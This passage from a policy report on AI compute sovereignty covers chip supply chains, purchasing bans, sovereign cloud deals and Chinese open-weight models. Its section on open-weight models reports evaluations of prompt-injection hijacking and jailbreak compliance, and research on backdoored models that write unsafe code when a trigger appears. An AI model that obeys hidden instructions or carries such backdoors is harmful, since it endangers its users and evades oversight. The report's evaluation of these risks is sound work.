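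The risk to the buyer depends largely on what else the feature can do. A chip that only answers a location check gives the seller information the owner has usually declared already. A chip that its maker could switch off remotely would be far more dangerous to own, because the maker's government could order a shutdown and a hacker with the right keys could cause one. None of the mechanisms that Newsroom America lists requires a shutdown function. Buyers could more easily trust that a chip has no such function if its maker published the code and let outside laboratories examine it, although these checks would have the same limits as any other.

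### Trusted foundries and purchasing bans

Governments that cannot prove a chip is safe often control who makes it. In 2004 the US Defense Department set up the Trusted Foundry programme with IBM, whose American factories made chips for weapons and intelligence systems under special security rules. The department later accredited dozens of other suppliers, including designers, mask makers and packaging companies. The programme makes it harder to alter a design during production, the threat Dorschel and colleagues studied.

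Its weakness is old technology. The armed forces buy too few chips to pay for a factory that makes the most advanced ones, and the government has little influence over the commercial companies that own such factories. In 2015 IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, whose main owner is a state fund in Abu Dhabi. Three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes of 7 nanometres and below, so it cannot make the most advanced AI processors. The government turned to Intel and in 2024 awarded it up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defence.

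The United States will also ban its agencies from buying products that contain chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Congress passed the ban in Section 5949 of the defence bill for 2023 but delayed its start by five years. A draft rule from February 2026 would put it into effect on December 23, 2027, with limited exceptions, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* notes that the ban also covers the companies' affiliates and that the government can add other companies later.

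Under this rule, an agency can reject a chip without finding anything wrong with it. That makes the ban simple in principle, but a supplier must still find out who made every small chip in its product. *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* warns that some companies may have to redesign products to replace the banned parts. A server maker that had turned to CXMT during the memory shortage might need a separate version for government customers. The rule does not stop private companies, such as a hospital or power company, from buying the same chips for their own use.

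China has comparable rules. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, the American memory-chip maker. The regulator said a security review had found serious risks, but it did not describe them. Later that year a state testing centre published a list of processors it considered "secure and reliable", and all 18 came from Chinese companies. As with the American ban, outsiders cannot tell how much of this policy is meant to protect security and how much is meant to support domestic producers.

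### Chinese open-weight models

A company that runs a downloaded DeepSeek or Moonshot model on its own servers avoids the risk of being cut off and sends no data to the developer. People who use DeepSeek's app, however, send their questions to servers in China. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 and B200 chips in the cloud.

A downloaded model's parameters are only numbers and cannot send data to anyone by themselves. The files and programs that come with them need more care, because files in some older formats can run code when a user opens them. A buyer can choose a format that stores only numbers and check that the file matches the one the developer published.

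These precautions do not remove flaws the model learned in training. CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Some tests measured hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents using American models to follow such instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

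Poor safety training explains these results at least as well as sabotage does. But the danger to a user is the same either way, and running the model locally does not remove it. An agent that handles email on a company's own servers can still obey an instruction in a message from outside.

The official evaluations differ in what they cover, so a buyer should check whether the testers looked at the risk it cares about.

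| Model | What the published evaluation covers | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Ability, cost, security and use | Behind American models, and much easier to hijack |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability, censorship and use | Heavy censorship in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability and cost | About eight months behind |
| Kimi K3 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Well below the best models |

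The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures what attackers could do with the model, so a company that uses it for bookkeeping can learn little about its own risk from the results. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, CAISI also tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026.

Testers can miss a flaw that appears mainly in a language they did not test. CAISI found that Kimi K2 censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. A European ministry that tested the model only in English could conclude that censorship was not a problem and then use it to summarise Chinese documents.

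The security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of its tests. The rate rose to 27% when the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely to be a side effect of political training than deliberate.

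Developers can also create such behaviour on purpose. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, then write unsafe code. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against it sometimes taught the model to recognise the cue more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The experiment does not show that any Chinese developer has done this, and an American developer could do it too.

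Outsiders can study the parameters of an open-weight model, which they cannot do with a closed model on the developer's servers. But nobody can yet read a model's parameters well enough to list everything it might do. The buyer can fix known flaws by training the model further, though unknown ones may remain.

American officials are considering restrictions on Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that they are alarmed by Kimi K3 because it combines strong coding skills with weak safeguards. It also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who thinks people should use excellent open models. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so Huang has an interest in their success.

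The danger to a buyer depends heavily on what the model is used for. A translator who checks every sentence can safely use a model that would be a poor choice for running an agent with access to passwords and payments. Programming falls between the two, because a model on an isolated server can still write a flawed program that an engineer later installs on a machine connected to the internet.

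## How far can a country diversify its suppliers or build its own?

A country that cannot prove that a foreign product is safe can look for another supplier or make its own. Governments often call this "sovereign AI", a loose term that covers everything from storing data at home to building chip factories. For computing power, it helps to ask separately where the data centre is, who owns it, who made its chips, and which countries' laws apply to it.

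### Which countries control their computing power?

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) counts countries by location, ownership and chips. It covers nine American, Chinese and European cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. These companies had 225 cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres), 132 of them with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The figures on domestic chip designers come from Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarises Oxford's research.

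| What a country has on its territory | Which countries have it |
|---|---|
| AI chips in a public cloud | 33 countries |
| Chips suited to training models | 24 countries |
| AI data centres that a domestic cloud company runs | The United States, China and a handful of European countries |
| AI chips from a domestic designer | The United States and China |

Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in these clouds, and South Africa the only African one. The census leaves out smaller local cloud companies and government supercomputers, so some countries have more computing power than it shows.

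The question of law is harder, because governments claim authority over their own companies abroad as well as over their own territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much computing power a foreign government could reach through the company that runs it. The paper used public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. For AI projects, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up 11% of the total value.

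These figures are rough. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, so the American share may be higher. Their data end in 2024 and include projects that may never open. But the World Bank also finds heavy reliance on American companies, which it estimates provide 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. The United States keeps its authority over American companies that operate data centres abroad, although the host country gains authority over the buildings.

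### A French data centre with American chips

Suppose a French company owns a data centre near Paris with 10,000 Nvidia B300s, which TSMC made in Taiwan. The company avoids only some of the risks of renting from an American cloud provider.

| Event | Effect on the French data centre |
|---|---|
| The US government orders American cloud companies to suspend French customers | None |
| American investigators demand data from American cloud companies | None, unless the French company also does business in the United States |
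| The US government stops chip exports to France | The 10,000 chips keep working, but the company cannot replace or add to them |
| A war stops production in Taiwan | The same |
| Someone has hidden a harmful function in the chips | No protection |

American law also limits how the French company uses its chips in France. Under the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, the company would need a licence to rent more than about 333 chips to a Chinese AI developer, even if each chip were only as powerful as a B200.

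French ownership does not protect data from every other government either. In 2025 a court in Ontario told the French company OVHcloud to give the Canadian police data that it stored in Europe, because the company also did business in Canada.

### "Sovereign" products from American companies

American companies now sell products that promise customers more control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) identifies 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the construction of "AI factories", or ready-made AI data centres. National telephone companies often run them. Such sales reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue.

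Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell "sovereign" cloud services under several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | Main protection | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American company runs the cloud, but the customer can hold the encryption keys | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The company cannot read the stored data without the keys | The company can suspend the service |
| A local company runs American technology | S3NS in France, which Thales controls and which uses Google's technology | A barrier to American demands for data | Updates and new chips |
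| The customer's system has no link to the American company's network | Google Distributed Cloud | The system can keep running if the link is cut | Updates, repairs and new chips |

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud employs only EU residents, but Amazon still owns it, so Meinhardt and colleagues think it gives less legal protection than a cloud run by a local partner. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which is useful but implies that they could receive such an order.

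Customers may not get what they were promised. American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI shelved a large British project that the UK government had counted on.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these products to the deals foreign oil companies made in the Middle East in the 20th century. Aramco, then an American company, presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in modernisation, much as Nvidia does today. In Iran, the company that became BP proposed complicated royalty formulas, which turned a political dispute over who should control the oil into a technical one about how to divide the money. Yew and colleagues fear that encryption and other "sovereignty controls" could similarly distract governments from asking who controls the technology. Later contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal control,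 but those that could not examine the companies' operations still had little real authority.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies wanted a resource the countries already had, while AI companies are selling one. This probably puts countries that buy AI in a weaker position than the oil producers. Saudi Arabia had taken full ownership of Aramco by 1980 and still had its oil. A government that seized a foreign company's AI data centre would own chips that soon became outdated, and the supplier could refuse to sell it more.

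Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a supplier really transfers. For example, Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Their general skills would still be useful after a break with Nvidia, but their experience with its software would help less with another company's chips.

### New chip factories

Governments have spent heavily to bring chip factories home, with mixed results.

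| Project | Planned cost or public support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $165 billion, with up to $6.6 billion in American grants | Making advanced chips since late 2024 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan | Up to 1.2 trillion yen in Japanese support for two factories | First factory open since late 2024, making older types of chip |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | Trillions of yen in public support, including about $4 billion approved in April 2026 | Working prototype transistors in 2025; mass production planned for 2027 |
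| TSMC and partners, Dresden, Germany | More than €10 billion, about half of it German aid | Production of older types of chip planned for 2027 |
| Intel, Magdeburg, Germany | €30 billion, with about €10 billion in German aid | Intel cancelled it in 2025 |

The Arizona factory matters most for AI. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell processors made there. But the processors still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and the packaging company Amkor does not expect to start production at its new Arizona plant until 2028.

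The extra cost of making AI chips in the United States is not a serious obstacle. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost 5% to 20% more than those from Taiwan. Suppose the silicon in a $40,000 AI chip cost $1,000 to make. A 20% premium would add only $200. The harder problems are that construction takes years, experienced workers are scarce, and suppliers must set up there too.

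Europe has much further to go. Its 2023 Chips Act set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the EU still has less than 10%, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). The briefing finds that the act put too much emphasis on huge factories and too little on advanced design, packaging, materials and demand from European industry. Local demand matters because a company will not keep a European factory busy if its customers are all in Asia and America.

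The European Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 on June 3, 2026, to replace the European Chips Act. It would support strategic projects, use public purchasing to encourage innovation and collect better information on supply chains, according to European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). The proposal went to the European Parliament's industry committee and was not yet law in early December.

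The EU is funding chip design separately, and Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026) reports on new support for start-ups. Designing one leading AI chip can cost several hundred million dollars, so €525 million could not support many competitors to Nvidia. In *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), the industry association ESIA calls for much more certainty, including dedicated chip funding in the next EU budget, and opposes rigid limits on moving technology within international companies.

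### Europe's cloud bill and national computing programmes

The Commission also proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3 to increase computing capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on foreign providers. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on November 18. Members of the European Parliament want the act to increase Europe's control over essential technology and help European companies compete abroad, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

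The bill would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance and use public purchasing to favour the more secure ones. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the bill treats dependence as an ordinary information-security risk. They expect it to preserve the status quo instead of helping Europe build its own open-source system.

Others fear that it will shut out useful suppliers. *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), published shortly before the bill by the American research group ICLE, opposes excluding providers because of their nationality. It recommends faster permits for data centres, better electricity grids and easier access to capital. These measures would help both European and American operators, so they would do more to ease the shortage of computing power than to reduce dependence on American companies.

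The Commission has already tried scoring sovereignty in its own purchasing. It judged cloud providers on legal and operational control for a contract worth up to €180 million over six years, according to ICLE. That is a tiny share of European cloud spending, but it gives European providers a customer and other public bodies a model for similar contracts.

National computing programmes can produce results sooner than chip factories, because they buy chips instead of making them. In 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for up to five AI "gigafactories", which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At $40,000 a chip, the chips for one would cost:

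100,000 × $40,000 = $4 billion

Five would cost $20 billion, not counting buildings, networks and power, so the programme needs private investors as well. Unless it finds another supplier, most of the money for chips will go to American companies.

India's programme is smaller. The government approved 103.72 billion rupees, about $1.2 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing power, models and data. One tender added 3,850 graphics processors and 1,050 of Google's AI chips. Singh and Sengupta note that India did not regularly publish how much researchers used the chips or what an hour of computing cost, so outsiders could not judge whether the money was well spent.

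### What a second brand of chip costs

Using more than one brand of chip requires extra software work. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's CUDA, while AMD, Google and Amazon have their own systems. Common tools hide many of the differences, but the fastest programs depend on code that engineers have tuned for one type of chip. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that moving from Nvidia to AMD or Intel requires extensive rewriting.

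Adapting programs to another brand of chip is proportionally most expensive for small buyers. If 20 engineers, at $250,000 each, needed a year to adapt a laboratory's programs, the work would cost $5 million. That is just over 1% of the price of 10,000 chips at $40,000 each, but more than twice the $2 million that a university would pay for 50 chips. AI coding agents can now do much of this work, but engineers still have to check the results, and an organisation that keeps both brands must test every major update on each.

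The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because different brands share suppliers and laws.

| Chip | Designer's country | Foundry | Main source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | United States | TSMC | South Korea and the United States |
| AMD Instinct | United States | TSMC | South Korea and the United States |
| Google TPU | United States | TSMC | South Korea and the United States |
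| Amazon Trainium | United States | TSMC | South Korea and the United States |
| Rebellions Rebel-Quad | South Korea | Samsung | South Korea |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | China | SMIC | Mostly China |

India's tender bought chips from different designers, but a blockade of Taiwan or an American embargo could stop deliveries of all of them. Buying from several American designers still protects a buyer if one raises its prices or sells a faulty product. The South Korean chip would also help if TSMC stopped production, but an American embargo could still cover it under the foreign direct product rule because Samsung uses American tools.

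Huawei's chips are the clearest alternative, but few buyers outside China can get them in quantity because Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand. Buyers also face American pressure. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using certain Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the required licence. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 Ascend chips, and her ministry withdrew the statement within a day. So far, most countries can use Chinese chips more as a threat in bargaining than as a second source of supply.

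### Open-weight models as a second source

A second model is much easier to get than a second chip, because anyone can download an open-weight one. China's Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The Next Web reported in October that France's Mistral had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4. Amazon released Ergo on December 1. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of Amazon's coding tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

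At one byte each, the parameters of Large 4 take up about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight B300s has about 2,300 gigabytes of HBM, so a ministry could run the model as a European fallback on a single server, for roughly $320,000 in chips. Serving a whole government would take many more servers.

If the United States barred Amazon from releasing another version of Ergo, a ministry in Brussels could keep using its copy, but the copy would fall behind newer models. A buyer with its own copy can therefore still depend on the foreign developer for improvements.

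Marciniak adds that open-weight models make it easier for new companies to compete, but that these companies still need advanced chips, large clouds and money. If a country keeps Large 4 in storage as a second model but rents all its computing power from Amazon, it still has only one supplier of computing power.

### A model for dividing the budget

Singh and Sengupta offer a mathematical model of how a government should divide its money. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), computing infrastructure (C), control over models (M) and norms (N), meaning how well its AI fits local languages and values. Each score rises quickly with the first spending and more slowly after that. They combine the scores into an index of sovereignty:

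S = w_D × D + w_C × C + w_M × M + w_N × N

The weights, w, add up to 1 and represent the government's priorities. In the model, data and computing power also reinforce each other, because a country needs both to train an AI model. The government should divide its budget so that the last rupee spent in each area raises the index by the same amount.

Singh and Sengupta do not estimate the weights from evidence. They suggest that ministries, states, academics and civil society groups could help choose them. The choice affects the answer a great deal. In their formula, the best level of openness to foreign technology, O, is

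O = (1 − α) × g ÷ (λ × p) − 1 ÷ k

where α is the importance of sovereignty relative to openness, g and k describe the benefits of openness, and λ and p describe its risks. With the invented values g = 1, k = 10 and λ × p = 0.6, a government that sets α at 0.7 should choose an openness of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it sets α at 0.5, the answer rises to 0.73. Nothing about the country or its suppliers has changed.

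Adding up the scores also assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on data, 0.1 on computing, 0.5 on models and 0.9 on norms has an index of 0.6. A country that scores 0.6 on everything has the same index, but a chip embargo would hurt the first country far more.

Singh and Sengupta recommend that India match its spending on data with computing time to use it, and build specialised models for fields such as health and farming instead of a frontier model. They would also write exit terms into contracts with foreign cloud companies. This advice does not depend on exact weights. The Gulf states can afford to do more at once because public money is less scarce there.

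### Self-reliance

China has gone furthest towards making everything itself. It has the best reason to, because it expects the United States to keep denying it advanced chips. It has built a large industry, but the chips it makes still provide only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia's do. No other country that lacks a full supply chain has a comparable domestic market to pay for one.

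Waiting for domestic products also delays the benefits of AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that countries behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from pursuing sovereignty. A hospital that refuses foreign AI until a domestic system is ready may give patients worse care for years. The argument is weaker for military and intelligence systems, where a cut-off or a hidden flaw could do much more damage.

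### Pooling

Countries that cannot afford independence alone could share the cost. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that they combine common rules with a small amount of shared computing power, so they could leave a foreign supplier if they had to. It argues that rules alone are weak because whoever controls the chips can ignore the rules when it matters most. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that countries in the same region pool resources.

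Pooling chips works well for training. If ten countries each buy 1,000 chips, they can together train a model that none could train alone in a reasonable time. Pooling works less well as emergency insurance, because an American embargo could hit all ten at once. If each country needed 1,000 chips and the shared reserve held 2,000, it could fully cover two countries, but splitting it equally among all ten would give each only 200. The members would need to agree in advance on who gets chips first, and the government that hosts the chips would be in the best position to break the agreement.

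### Hedging between Washington and Beijing

A country can also buy from both the United States and China, so that neither can cut it off completely and each has to compete for its business. Few do this with data centres. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. They found American but not Chinese operators in 26 countries, and Chinese but not American operators in eight.

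Buying from both the United States and China has become harder as the United States makes access to its best chips depend on limiting ties with China. The Emirati company G42, for example, had to remove its Huawei equipment. Using models from both countries is easier, since a government can download a Chinese model without signing an agreement or telling the United States.

Brookings (2026), an American think tank, recommends a milder version that it calls "managed interdependence". A government would list its dependencies at each step, diversify where the cost is reasonable, and require products that work with those of other suppliers. This advice helps a ministry buying cloud services more than a buyer of advanced chips, who has few suppliers to choose from.

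### Holding something the supplier needs

The Netherlands depends on American chips and cloud services, but American chipmaking depends on the Dutch company ASML. This helps explain why the Dutch government could negotiate its own controls on ASML's exports.

A country that restricts exports to put pressure on a buyer can lose its leverage, because the buyer may find other suppliers. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals that South Korea needed, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean factories kept running, and the government and companies paid for new sources at home and elsewhere. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, but some of its customers had already changed suppliers.

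The other side can also work to reduce its dependence. Each factory TSMC opens in Arizona makes the United States a little less vulnerable to losing Taiwan's production, and so gives it a little less reason to protect Taiwan.

Few countries can copy this strategy, and the Dutch government did not plan ASML's lead as a defence against American pressure. A country starting now would do better to support a specialised product in which its companies already lead, such as Germany's optics for lithography machines, than to build a general chip industry from nothing.
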